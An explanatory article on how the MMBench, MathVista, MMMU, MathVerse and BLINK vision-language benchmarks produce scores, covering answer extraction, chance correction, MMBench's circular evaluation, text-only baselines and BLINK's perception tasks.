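# What MMMU, MathVista, MathVerse, BLINK and MMBench measure, and what their scores show

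## How a test of image understanding produces a score

MMBench, MathVista, MMMU, MathVerse and BLINK are benchmarks for vision-language models, AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare models. These five, released by research groups in Asia and North America in 2023 and 2024, became standard tests. Their questions range from counting apples in a photograph to working out a voltage from a circuit diagram. The score is usually the percentage of right answers. It depends on the model's ability and on how the benchmark's makers worded the questions, marked the answers and averaged the results.

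### What a vision-language model is

Most vision-language models join an image encoder to a language model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple form of this design. The encoder, a neural network for images, turns each small patch of the picture into a list of numbers. A connecting network, the projector, converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the question as one sequence. In the paper's largest system, the encoder has about 400 million parameters (numbers set during training), the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion.

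Nearly all of that system is therefore a text model, which learned from text alone before developers attached an encoder to it. It can use what it learned about birds, electronics or French history on every question, whether or not the answer requires the picture. Widely used encoders learn by matching pictures to captions, and *From Pixels to Words* (2026) argues that this training favours the general meaning of a scene at the expense of texture and exact geometry.

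Some recent models don't follow this pattern. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) note in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* that Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch along with the rest of the model, and that other models drop the encoder and feed image patches directly into the main network. These models also learn from large amounts of text, so the point about background knowledge applies to them too.

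### From one item to an average

An item is one test question together with its image or images, any answer options, and its answer key, which is the answer the benchmark counts as correct. In an invented example, the image is a photograph of a market stall with a chalkboard that lists apples at 2 euros a kilo and pears at 3. The question is what two kilos of pears cost. The options are (A) 4 euros, (B) 5 euros, (C) 6 euros and (D) 8 euros, and the key is C.

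The model receives all of this and returns the sentence "The board lists pears at 3 euros a kilo, so two kilos come to 6 euros." The answer is right, but it contains no letter for a program to compare with the key. Converting the sentence to C is called answer extraction, and benchmarks do it differently. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues) searches the response for numbers and concluding phrases. If it finds no valid answer, it picks an option at random for a multiple-choice item and marks an open question wrong. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) looks for an option letter first and, if that fails, has the language model GPT-4 match the response to the closest option. *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to extract the answer, then converts it to the required format, such as a letter or a whole number.

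The method used to extract answers can change a score substantially. When Liu and colleagues used letter matching alone, a model named VisualGLM-6B scored 39.9%; adding GPT-4 as an extractor raised its score by 23.2 points. The gain was 3.6 points for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Letter matching alone therefore partly measured whether a model answered with a letter. GPT-4 also makes extraction mistakes, and its results matched those of human readers on 91.5% of a sample of about 420 responses that letter matching could not handle.

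Random replacement has a different drawback, which is that it can hide how often a model fails to answer. When Lee and colleagues ran their largest system on BLINK's multi-image tasks, 44.5% of its responses contained no usable answer, and the scoring program picked an option at random for each. The reported accuracy was 39.6%. Random picks are right about 37% of the time on those tasks, so about 16 or 17 of the 39.6 percentage points probably came from random picks.

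Once the program has the answer C, it compares that answer with the key and records 1 for a match or 0 for a miss. Accuracy is the mean of these marks, so 600 matches on 1,000 items make 60%. Benchmarks differ in how they calculate the overall mean. MMMU pools all its items, so technology and engineering, with 2,784 test items, has nearly three times the weight of the humanities and social sciences, with 947. BLINK takes the plain mean of 14 task accuracies, so a task with few items counts as much as one with many. Some reported scores cover only part of a benchmark. The main MathVista results use a subset of 1,000 of its 6,141 items, and for several models the MMMU paper gives a score on the 900 validation items only.

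A mark of 1 or 0 doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Lu and colleagues had people check 250 responses from Google's Bard and found that 8.1% gave a correct answer with a wholly wrong explanation, and another 6.8% gave a correct answer with a partly wrong one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *MATHVERSE*, object that a model that reasons soundly for several steps and makes a mistake only in the last one gets the same zero as a model that understood nothing.

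### Perception, knowledge and reasoning

Yue and colleagues designed MMMU to measure three skills, and the same division is useful for the other four benchmarks.

Perception is getting information out of the image. An example is judging which of two points marked on a photograph is closer to the camera. This requires looking at the photograph, because knowledge about the world can't supply the answer.

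Using knowledge means supplying a fact that the image does not contain. For example, in the diagrams that computer scientists draw of simple machines, a double circle marks a state in which the machine accepts its input, and someone can see the double circle without knowing that.

Reasoning is working from what one has seen and knows to a conclusion. With the prices on the chalkboard already in hand, deciding whether three kilos of apples cost more than two kilos of pears takes two multiplications and a comparison. (They cost the same.)

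Many items test perception, knowledge and reasoning together. One MMMU item shows a transistor circuit and asks for the voltage between two of the transistor's terminals. The test-taker must read the supply voltages and resistances off the diagram, recall Ohm's law, divide 5 volts by 4 kilo-ohms to get 1.25 milliamperes, multiply that current by another resistance of 5 kilo-ohms, and subtract the result, 6.25 volts, from 10. The correct answer is 3.75 volts. A test-taker who gets the answer wrong scores zero, whether the mistake was misreading a resistor, forgetting the law or subtracting incorrectly.

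Models with different weaknesses can get the same average score. Suppose every item requires perception, knowledge and reasoning, and success in each is independent of success in the others. A model that perceives correctly 95% of the time, has the needed knowledge 70% of the time and reasons correctly 90% of the time will solve 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 60%, of the items. A model that perceives correctly 70% of the time, has the needed knowledge 95% of the time and reasons equally well will also solve about 60%. Real items are more complicated, since knowledge can sometimes make up for poor perception.

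A comparison by Liu and colleagues provides direct evidence of the mixing. The models they compared, all from the LLaVA family, share an image encoder and the same image-and-text training data but have different language models. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter language model with a stronger 20-billion-parameter one raised the overall MMBench score from 66.9% to 72.3%. Accuracy on coarse perception items, such as recognising the style or setting of a picture, rose from 73.1% to 78.3%. The score alone is not enough to tell whether the better language model made fuller use of the same visual information or guessed better.

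In *BLINK*, Fu, Hu and colleagues criticise earlier tests mainly for mixing visual perception with work that a language model can do. One of their examples is an MMBench item with a picture of a bird and the question "Why is this hummingbird called ruby-throated?", which already names the bird. They argue that the visual part of the task ends with recognising the hummingbird, and that the language model does the rest.

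Sorting a model's errors by hand can partly explain why it fails. Yue and colleagues had experts examine 150 of GPT-4V's mistakes on MMMU, and they attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge, 26% to reasoning, and the rest to causes such as misread text and refusals. But the boundaries between these categories are partly conventional. Yue and colleagues counted a failure to interpret a specialist symbol as missing knowledge, although it could also be counted as a failure of perception. MMBench classifies celebrity recognition as perception, although it also requires having learned who the person is.

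### Chance level and text-only accuracy

A model can score points on multiple-choice questions by guessing. The chance level is the accuracy expected from picking options at random, which is 50% with two options, 25% with four and 10% with ten. For open questions, where the model must write its own answer, the chance level is zero by the usual convention.

The five benchmarks mix these formats in different proportions, so their chance levels differ. In BLINK, seven tasks have two options, one has three and six have four, which gives a mean chance level of 38.09%. Random choice scores 23.9% on MMMU's test set, 17.9% on MathVista and 12.4% on MathVerse; the last two are low because both contain many open questions. MMBench's scoring rule, circular evaluation, requires a right answer under every rotation of the options, so random choice scores far below the roughly 25% it would otherwise get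 on four-option items.

Chance-corrected accuracy puts such scores on a common scale:

chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Random guessing comes out at 0 and a perfect result at 1, while a model that does worse than chance gets a negative value. The top of the fraction is the gain over guessing, and the bottom is the largest gain possible. Applied to a raw score of 60%, the formula gives:

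- two options: (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20
- four options: (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47
- ten options: (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.56

A raw score of 60% would therefore become a corrected score of 0.35 on BLINK, 0.47 on MMMU's test set and 0.54 on MathVerse. The correction comes from educational testing, and *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026) adapts a version of it for vision-language models. None of the five benchmarks uses the correction for its headline score, but some newer ones do, including *SITE* (2025), a test of spatial understanding.

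There are two ways to apply the formula when the number of options varies, and they can give different scores. The first applies it once, to the overall accuracy and the overall chance level. The second, which *MuseBench* (2026) uses, corrects each item separately and then averages the results. Under this method, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1 divided by the number of wrong options, which is −1 with two options and −1/3 with four. On a test with equal numbers of two-option and four-option items, a model with 60% overall accuracy always scores 0.36 by the first method. By the second, it scores 0.40 if it got 80% of the two-option items and 40% of the four-option items right, and 0.27 if those percentages are reversed.

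The formula corrects only for random guessing, so a model that rules out two absurd options before it guesses will still score above zero. On MathVista, guessing frequent answers scored 26.3%, 8.4 points above random choice.

Text-only accuracy, measured by giving a model the question and options without the image, is a more demanding baseline than chance. It reflects background knowledge and clues in the wording as well as luck, so it can be far above chance. On MMMU's validation items, where chance is 26.4%, Lee and colleagues' largest system scored 63.6% without the images and 71.4% with them.

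### Why new tests appeared in 2023

Researchers already had large collections of questions about images. The best known was VQAv2, a 2017 set of short-answer questions about everyday photographs. By 2023 it had several weaknesses as a test of the new models.

Liu and colleagues point out that VQAv2 and similar sets accept only answers that match the key exactly, so "bicycle" is marked wrong where the key is "bike". Models that answered in full sentences lost the most marks. In slides for an October 2024 talk, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2024) show GPT-4V suggesting travel photography as the genre of a photography book. Exact matching rejects this response because the key was "Arts & Photography". Human judges could have recognised such answers, but they are expensive, and a different panel may not reach the same verdicts.

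The older sets were also becoming too easy, and they covered mostly everyday knowledge. Yue and colleagues report that CogVLM, which had reached 85% on VQAv2, scored 30.1% on their own university-level questions, about six points above chance. Developers also couldn't tell from one overall score on an older set which ability a model lacked. The five benchmarks, listed in the table in order of release, were designed to fix different parts of these problems.

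| Benchmark | Date | Makers | Number of items | Answer format | Intended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 2023, revised April 2024 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Nanyang Technological University and others | 3,217 in the revised version | Multiple choice, 2 to 4 options | 20 separate abilities in perception and reasoning |
| MathVista | 2023 | University of California, Los Angeles; University of Washington; Microsoft Research | 6,141 | 55.2% multiple choice, 44.8% free-form | Mathematical reasoning with charts, figures, diagrams and photographs |
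| MMMU | 2023 | IN.AI Research, University of Waterloo, Ohio State University and others | 11,550 | 94% multiple choice, 6% open | University-level knowledge and reasoning in 30 subjects |
| MathVerse | 2024 | Chinese University of Hong Kong; Shanghai AI Laboratory; University of California, Los Angeles | 2,612 problems in six versions each, 15,672 in all | 62.4% multiple choice, 37.6% free-form | Whether models use the diagram in school mathematics |
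| BLINK | 2024 | University of Pennsylvania, University of Washington, Allen Institute for AI and others | 3,807 | Multiple choice, 2 to 4 options, some of them images | Visual perception that is hard to replace with a verbal description |

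## MMBench and the test of consistent answers

MMBench appeared in July 2023 as an alternative to exact matching, which rejected many right answers, and to human judging, which was costly and used small question sets. OwlEval, for example, had 82 questions. Liu and colleagues made every item multiple choice and kept the scoring automatic, using a language model to match free-form replies to options. They gave credit for an item only if the model being tested answered it correctly with the options in several different orders.

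### Twenty categories of items

The makers also wanted to show developers which abilities a model lacked. They separated perception from reasoning and divided the two into six groups and 20 categories. The table gives the item counts for the revised 2024 version and an example from Liu and colleagues for each group.

| Group | Items | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse perception | 902 | Image style, scene, emotion, quality, topic | Is the mood of a picture cozy, anxious, happy or angry? |
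| Fine-grained perception, single object | 720 | Object localisation, attribute recognition, celebrity recognition, text recognition | Is an object a circle, triangle, square or rectangle? |
| Fine-grained perception, several objects | 446 | Spatial relationship, attribute comparison, action recognition | Which country on a map lies north of the one circled in blue? |
| Attribute reasoning | 409 | Physical property, function, identity | What is the profession of the people in a picture? |
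| Relation reasoning | 432 | Social, physical and natural relations | Is the relationship between two creatures predatory, competitive, parasitic or symbiotic? |
| Logical reasoning | 308 | Structured image-text understanding, future prediction | According to an image, which hobby is liked the least? |

Models with similar overall scores can differ in particular skills. On the revised test set, Liu and colleagues report overall scores of 74.3% for GPT-4V and 75.4% for Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max. Qwen-VL-Max was 13.4 points ahead in fine-grained perception of single objects, while GPT-4V was 8.7 points ahead in logical reasoning. Refusals explain part of the perception gap. GPT-4V declined to answer 1.8% of prompts, and 74% of the questions it refused were about celebrities, which count towards the single-object perception score.

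MMBench's category names describe their items only loosely. Counting apples comes under object localisation, a perception category, while counting the tennis balls on a racket comes under physical relation, a reasoning category. One item in the original version describes a snowboarding experiment and asks which question the experiment can answer. Liu and colleagues file it under identity reasoning, which they define as predicting who a person is, for example from clothing and appearance. Developers therefore have to read a category's items to interpret a low score in it.

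### Sources, splits and languages

The researchers wrote 10 to 20 examples for each category, and student volunteers collected more from the internet and public datasets. In the revised version, Liu and colleagues trace 2,590 items, about 80%, to the internet. The datasets that contributed most are COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with 179 items, and ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, with 156. The volunteers took dataset images from validation sets, which developers should not use for training, but some models may still have been trained on them.

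About 40% of the items form a development set with public answer keys. The other 60% form the test set, whose keys are secret, and developers submit their models' answers to a server for marking. The server had processed more than 20,000 submissions by September 2024, according to Liu and colleagues. Many published scores come from the development set instead. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, uses that set by default and prompts models to reason step by step, according to its documentation. Two scores labelled "MMBench" may therefore come from different items and prompts.

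A Chinese version followed in October 2023. GPT-4 translated the questions and options, and people checked the translations. Because the images and answer keys are the same, comparing results on the two versions shows how much a score depends on language. In the revised version, MiniGPT4-13B scored 38.8% on the English test set and 13.2% on the Chinese one. Models that scored above 70% in English lost at most about two points in Chinese. Liu and colleagues suggest that an imbalance between English and Chinese training text explains the gaps.

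### Circular evaluation on one item

In a single pass, the model answers each question once, so lucky guesses earn credit. Some models also favour certain letters. Liu and colleagues plotted the choices of three models, and one picked B in 42.1% of its answers, although B was correct only 26.4% of the time.

Circular evaluation addresses both problems. The model gets each question once per option, with the first option moved to the end of the list after each pass. The letters stay in place, so the correct answer has a different letter each time. In the paper's example, the question is how many apples are in a picture, and the answer is 4.

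| Pass | A | B | C | D | Correct letter | Model's letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A | A |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | D | D |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | C | B |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | B | B |

The model chose "1" in the third pass and "4" in the other three, so it gets no credit for the item. With a single pass it would have got full credit. In practice the program stops at the first mistake, because later passes can't change the result.

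Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of four-option items and guesses at random on the rest, with a fresh guess in each pass. Its expected scores are:

- single pass: 0.60 + 0.40 × 1/4 = 0.70
- circular: 0.60 + 0.40 × (1/4)⁴ = 0.60 + 0.40/256 ≈ 0.602

A guess has to be right four times in a row, which happens once in 256 attempts. The circular score is therefore almost equal to the share of items the model answers without guessing, and to the chance-corrected accuracy of the single pass, (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. Circular testing takes fewer than four times as many prompts as a single pass, because testing stops at the first mistake. An item the model can answer takes four prompts and a guessed item takes about 1.3 on average, so this model needs about 2.9 prompts per item.

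A model that always answers A does even worse, scoring zero on every item, because the correct answer is A in only one of the four passes. A single pass would have given it about 25%.

Random guessing succeeds more often on items with fewer options, passing one in 27 items with three options and one in four with two. Over all rotations in MMBench, the correct letter is A in 26.4% of prompts, C in 25.1% and D in 22.1%. Since only four-option items have a D, these figures imply that about 84% of items have four options, 11% have three and 5% have two. Random guessing would then pass about 2% of all items.

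The rule also penalises inconsistent answers, so a circular score reflects both knowledge and consistency. If a model has a 95% chance of answering an item correctly in each pass, independently of the other passes, it will get all four right only 81% of the time.

Rotation uses only four of the 24 possible orders of four options, so it doesn't test every kind of consistency. In the apple example, "3" comes right after "4" in every pass except the one where "4" is last. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) includes a measure that uses all six orders of three options, so the order of the two wrong options also varies. But it averages accuracy over the orders, so a random guesser would still score about 33%.

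### How a language model reads the replies

Letter matching fails on replies that contain no option letter, such as GPT-4V's reply that the little girl was sitting in the middle. It can also fail when a reply mentions several letters, as when GPT-4V explained why Solution B was more concentrated than Solution A.

In such cases, a language model is instructed instead to choose the option closest in literal meaning, without inferring anything from its own knowledge. If no option fits, it returns the letter Z.

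The first version used GPT-3.5 to match replies to answer options. Liu and colleagues compared its choices with those of six volunteers on 376 replies that letter matching could not handle, and found 87.0% agreement. In about 70% of the disagreements, either GPT-3.5 or the volunteers had found no matching option. The researchers examined the other 15 cases and judged GPT-3.5 right in seven, the volunteers right in two, and the reply ambiguous in six. Because some disagreements came from human mistakes or unclear replies, the 87.0% figure does not measure GPT-3.5's accuracy.

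The 91.5% agreement reported earlier was measured on a new sample with GPT-4, the default extractor for the revised version. The choice of extractor has little effect on the final scores, since letter matching handles many replies without it. When Liu and colleagues tried four different extractors, the scores of GPT-4V and the other leading commercial models moved by at most 0.3 points. The largest change was about 1.4 points, for VisualGLM-6B, the model for which letter matching failed most often.

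### Scores at launch and in 2024

The next table shows how far scores on the development sets fell when Liu and colleagues (2023) and Liu and colleagues (2024) switched from a single pass to circular evaluation. The last column gives the single-pass accuracy corrected for chance, assuming four options per item. If lucky guesses were the only reason for the fall, the corrected accuracy would nearly match the circular score.

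| Model | Version of MMBench | Single pass | Circular | Chance-corrected single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra | 2023 | 69.9% | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 2023 | 61.3% | 36.0% | 48.4% |
| LLaVA | 2023 | 56.1% | 38.7% | 41.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2023 | 50.3% | 24.3% | 33.7% |
| OpenFlamingo | 2023 | 34.6% | 4.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4V | 2024 | 85.1% | 74.3% | 80.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 2024 | 85.1% | 76.4% | 80.1% |
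| InternLM-XComposer2 | 2024 | 83.8% | 79.1% | 78.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 2024 | 75.8% | 67.2% | 67.7% |

For Shikra, InternLM-XComposer2 and LLaVA-v1.5-13B, the last two columns differ by about a point or less, so luck can explain nearly all of the fall. InstructBLIP scored 12 points below its corrected score, which suggests that many of its right answers depended on the order of the options. It scored 5.2 points higher than LLaVA on a single pass but 2.7 points lower under circular evaluation.

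A survey, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), reports a typical fall of 10 to 20% and attributes it to sensitivity to superficial cues such as option order. The table supports this for InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. But a fall of that size alone doesn't show this sensitivity, because a model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would also lose about 10 points.

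At launch, Kosmos-2 scored 58.2% under both single-pass and circular scoring. Its testers compared the probability the model assigned to each option when combined with the question, instead of asking it for a letter. The order of the options doesn't affect those probabilities, so a lucky choice in the first pass stays correct in all the others. Kosmos-2's circular score therefore still includes lucky guesses and isn't directly comparable with Shikra's 58.8%.

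On the 2023 test set, Shikra (60.2%) and Kosmos-2 (58.2%) were the only models above 50%. Scores on logical reasoning were especially low, averaging 17.8%. By March 2024, InternLM-XComposer2 had the best overall score, 78.1% on the revised test set. But no model scored above 68% on image quality, spatial relationships, physical relations or structured images such as charts. The items that every model failed included one on identifying the second brightest of four images.

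### Items that need no image, and version 1.1

Circular evaluation removes nearly all lucky guesses and any gain from favoring one answer position. It does not detect a model that can answer without the image, because that model will be right in every rotation. The snowboarding item, for example, can be answered from its text alone. In the text, Madelyn rides down a hill with and without wax on her board while Tucker times her. The two options are whether a thin or a thick layer of wax is faster, and whether wax is faster than no wax.

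*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) measured how often models could answer questions from the original development set without the images. Under circular evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.2% and Gemini Pro 18.4%. InternLM-XComposer2 scored 26.2% without the images and 79.6% with them. These text-only scores are far above what random guessing would produce. They may reflect knowledge shortcuts, clues in the wording or items memorised in training, and circular evaluation can't distinguish between these causes.

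The 2023 paper describes no check for such items. The revised version, V1.1, which Liu and colleagues described in April 2024, added one. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Qwen-Max tried every item without its image, and if enough of them answered correctly, a person inspected the item and removed it if it was unsuitable. The main paper sets the threshold at more than half of the models, which would be at least two of the three, while the supplement by Liu and colleagues sets it at more than two, which would be all three. One rejected item asked which part of an apple tree might grow into a new tree, with a seed and a leaf as the options. Another listed three true statements about zinc, followed by the option that all of them were correct.

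A second filter flagged items as possibly faulty if five vision-language models, given the image, all failed them. A person then checked each flagged item. This caught a question about the function of an object whose options included both "Cooking" and "Cook Soup". The filter would miss an item with a wrong answer key if at least one model gave the same wrong answer.

After the filtering, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.9% on the test set without images, close to the roughly 2% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the filter worked against GPT-4, but weaker evidence about other models, because GPT-4 was used to help choose which items to remove. A model not used in the filtering, or one trained later, might still answer more items correctly without the images. Running the test again without images checks this directly, and *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark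 for vision-language models, includes such a run.

V1.1 also increased the number of items from 2,974 to 3,217 and the minimum per category from about 75 to 125. Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable. On the development sets, the smaller MiniGPT-4 rose from 24.3% to 32.7%, while InstructBLIP-13B fell from 44.0% to 40.9%. Both the items and the extractor changed, so these figures don't show how much each change contributed. Newer models score much higher, up to 92.8% on LLM Stats' *MMBench-V1.1* leaderboard.

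## BLINK and perception that is hard to put into words

BLINK collects questions that a one-sentence description of the picture should not be enough to answer. The filter in MMBench V1.1 removes questions that a model can answer from the text alone, but it keeps those that such a description would answer, such as whether the person in the picture is about to laugh or cry.

Fu and colleagues went back to older problems in computer vision, a field that began by treating an image as the projection of a three-dimensional scene. Typical problems were judging how far away a surface is, working out how the camera moved between two pictures, and matching points that show the same physical spot in two photographs. People make these judgements almost at once but find them hard to put into words. For example, someone looking at a photograph of a brick wall would struggle to explain over the phone which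 brick a small circle marks, and the listener would struggle to find that brick in a second photograph taken from the side.

### Fourteen tasks from older datasets

BLINK's 3,807 items use 7,358 images. For most of the 14 tasks, Fu and colleagues turned images and annotations from existing datasets into questions. They then checked all the items by hand and removed ambiguous ones.

Two tasks involve comparing marked points in a single image. In relative depth (248 items), the model must identify which of two points is closer to the camera. The answer key comes from human annotations in the Depth in the Wild dataset. In relative reflectance (268 items), it must determine which of two surfaces is darker, ignoring shading, or whether they are about the same. A white wall in shadow can look darker than a grey wall in sunlight, so the model has to separate the surface's own color from the effect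 of the lighting.

Three tasks show a reference point in one image and four candidate points in another. Visual correspondence (344 questions) uses two pictures of the same scene from different angles or in different light. The source dataset, HPatches, includes the geometric transformation between the pictures, which gives the matching point exactly. In semantic correspondence (279), the model must find the same part on another object of the same kind, such as the pedal on a different bicycle. In functional correspondence (260), the model is given an action, such as mixing or pulling out a nail, and must pick the point on a second object that plays the same role in that action.

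Another four tasks concern the layout of a scene:

- Multi-view reasoning (266) shows two frames from a video, and the model must say whether the camera was moving left or right.
- Spatial relation (286) asks yes-or-no questions such as whether a cow is ahead of a person.
- Object localisation (247) shows two boxes around an object, one of them shifted by random noise, and asks which fits better.
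- Counting (240) offers the right number and three random ones.

Most of the other tasks involve comparing whole images or pieces of them. In jigsaw (300), the model chooses which of two tiles fills a blacked-out part of a picture. In art style (234), it chooses which of two paintings shares the style of a third, and in visual similarity (271), which of two images looks more like a reference. In forensic detection (264), it must identify the one real photograph shown with three synthetic images of similar scenes. Fu and colleagues made the synthetic images by giving captions to the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, then searched online with the same captions for real photographs. The IQ test (300) contains puzzles from public websites, such as choosing the image that continues a pattern.

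About half of the items, 1,946, have marks drawn on the image, because words alone can't identify the spot the question is about. The correspondence tasks use red circles with a radius of 10 pixels on images resized to a height of 1,024 pixels, so each circle's diameter is about 2% of the image's height. Reflectance items have white circles to avoid confusion with the surface colours, and localisation items have a red box and a green box.

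### Human, model and specialist scores

The table gives test-set accuracy in per cent, as Fu and colleagues report it. They added GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, in the published version of the paper.

| Task | Chance | Human | Gemini Pro | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 50 | 99.2 | 50.0 | 58.9 | 64.5 |
| Relative reflectance | 33.3 | 95.1 | 46.3 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| Visual correspondence | 25 | 99.4 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 71.5 |
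| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 96.1 | 22.1 | 30.0 | 45.7 |
| Functional correspondence | 25 | 80.8 | 32.3 | 31.5 | 39.2 |
| Multi-view reasoning | 50 | 92.5 | 41.4 | 58.7 | 60.2 |
| Spatial relation | 50 | 98.3 | 67.1 | 72.0 | 76.9 |
| Object localisation | 50 | 98.0 | 46.4 | 50.4 | 56.0 |
| Counting | 25 | 93.8 | 65.0 | 60.8 | 51.7 |
| Jigsaw | 50 | 99.0 | 54.0 | 62.7 | 58.0 |
| Art style | 50 | 95.3 | 49.6 | 78.6 | 82.9 |
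| Visual similarity | 50 | 96.7 | 55.9 | 83.1 | 65.4 |
| Forensic detection | 25 | 100.0 | 45.5 | 30.3 | 85.6 |
| IQ test | 25 | 80.0 | 27.3 | 24.7 | 30.0 |
| Reported average | 38.09 | 95.70 | 45.72 | 51.26 | 59.03 |

At BLINK's launch, GPT-4V averaged 13.17 points above chance and Gemini Pro 7.63, which correspond to chance-corrected accuracies of 0.21 and 0.12. GPT-4V did well on art style and visual similarity, but was within about six points of chance on reflectance, localisation, forensics, the IQ test, and semantic and functional correspondence. GPT-4o's average was nearly eight points higher than GPT-4V's, mainly because it did better on forensics and visual correspondence, but it scored almost 18 points lower on visual similarity.

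BLINK's reported human average of 95.70% leaves out the IQ test, which the model averages include. The mean of all 14 human scores in the table is 94.6%, so GPT-4V trailed people by an average of 43.3 points instead of the reported 44.4.

BLINK's human score of 95.70% comes from two of the paper's coauthors, who answered each task, and the description of the procedure mentions no time limit. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of viewing time with 960 items from ten benchmarks other than BLINK, reduced to two options each. Participants scored 66.9% when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. A similarly brief look would probably lower BLINK's human scores too, so the 95.70% is best read as evidence that careful people can solve the items.

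Specialist vision models, each built for one kind of problem, scored well above GPT-4V on six BLINK tasks. On the validation set, a matching method called DIFT chose the right point in 96.5% of visual correspondence items, compared with 42.4% for Gemini Pro and 33.7% for GPT-4V. Depth Anything scored 97.6% on relative depth, where GPT-4V scored 59.7%, and LoFTR scored 90.2% on multi-view reasoning, where GPT-4V scored 55.6%. The specialists for reflectance, semantic correspondence and forensics were less accurate, at 77.6%, 71.2% and 68.9%, but still well ahead of both general models.

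These results show that the images contain enough information for most of the answers. But the comparison is not like-for-like, because Depth Anything produces a map of distances and does not read questions. The testers presumably looked up the two marked points on that map themselves, whereas GPT-4V had to find the marks. Fu and colleagues suggest treating specialists as a rough upper bound, but GPT-4o soon passed that bound in forensics, scoring 85.6% on the test set.

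### Replacing the image with a caption

Fu and colleagues tested how many of each benchmark's questions can be answered from a written description of the images. They had GPT-4V write a detailed caption for every image, including the position of any circles, without being given the question. A text-only version of GPT-4 then had to answer the question using only the caption.

This arrangement scored 5.7 points higher on MMBench than GPT-4V did with the images. On MMMU it scored 47.2%, 9.6 points lower than GPT-4V but far above chance. On BLINK it did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues conclude that captions carry the visual information MMBench needs and much of what MMMU needs, while BLINK requires visual information that general captions don't convey.

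On MMBench, most of GPT-4 Turbo's success probably came from the captions, because it could answer few of the original items with neither image nor caption. On MMMU, background knowledge may account for more of the score. In line with the caption result, *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) later reported that a text-only model scored over 75% on a set of visual reasoning questions when larger vision-language models wrote the captions.

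The BLINK result is harder to interpret because GPT-4V wrote the captions and did poorly on BLINK itself. If it misjudged which point was closer, its caption would be wrong or omit this. A better observer, or one who knew the question, could write "point B is closer". The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4V's general captions left out what BLINK tests, but not that words could never convey it.

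A separate measurement supports the claim that BLINK depends heavily on its images. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with and without the images. Without them, it kept 83% of its raw accuracy on BLINK and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. Correcting for lucky guesses lowers these figures to 27% for BLINK and 66% for MathVerse.

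### Whether models see without perceiving

Low scores alone don't establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that these models "can see but not perceive", and some of the launch scores have little to do with perception. Qwen-VL-Max scored 3.3% on jigsaw, where blind guessing would score 50%, so most of its replies probably contained no usable choice. Nine of the 13 open models scored exactly 46.32% on visual similarity, as they would if each gave the same letter every time. BLINK presents each item only once, so always giving the same letter earns credit that it wouldn't under circular evaluation.

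A later model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shows a similar problem. When *The Cost of Language* (2026) restricted it to choosing one of four letters, the model scored 17.7% on functional correspondence and 19.3% on the IQ test, both below the 25% expected from guessing.

Unfamiliar input formats also lower scores. Eight tasks use several images, but only GPT-4V and Gemini Pro accepted more than one in the launch tests, so the other models received the images joined side by side. When Fu and colleagues gave GPT-4V joined images too, its score fell from 37.2% to 25.0% on visual correspondence, which is chance level for that task, and from 83.1% to 71.3% on visual similarity. Refusals also lowered scores. With a setting that makes replies more random, GPT-4V declined to answer more often and averaged 38.15% per run, almost exactly chance level for the benchmark overall.

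Fu and colleagues also examined 140 of GPT-4V's errors, ten from each task. In 28.5% the model failed to make out small regions or edges, and in 20% it put the circled point in the wrong place. In another 12.9% it read the image correctly but reasoned wrongly, and in 6.4% it refused to answer. A model that misplaces the circle may judge depth correctly, but at the wrong spot. Low resolution makes misplacing the circle more likely. If an encoder shrinks the image to 336 pixels and cuts it into patches 14 pixels wide, a BLINK circle is about 7 pixels across, or half the width of a patch.

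Several tasks also fit the premise badly. Counts and spatial relations are easy to put into words, and the early models got some of their best scores on these tasks. The IQ test requires deliberate reasoning, and Fu and colleagues exempt it from their claim that people answer in a blink. Knowledge can help with the art style task. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *VLMs Need Words* that models match styles better when they recognise the artist.

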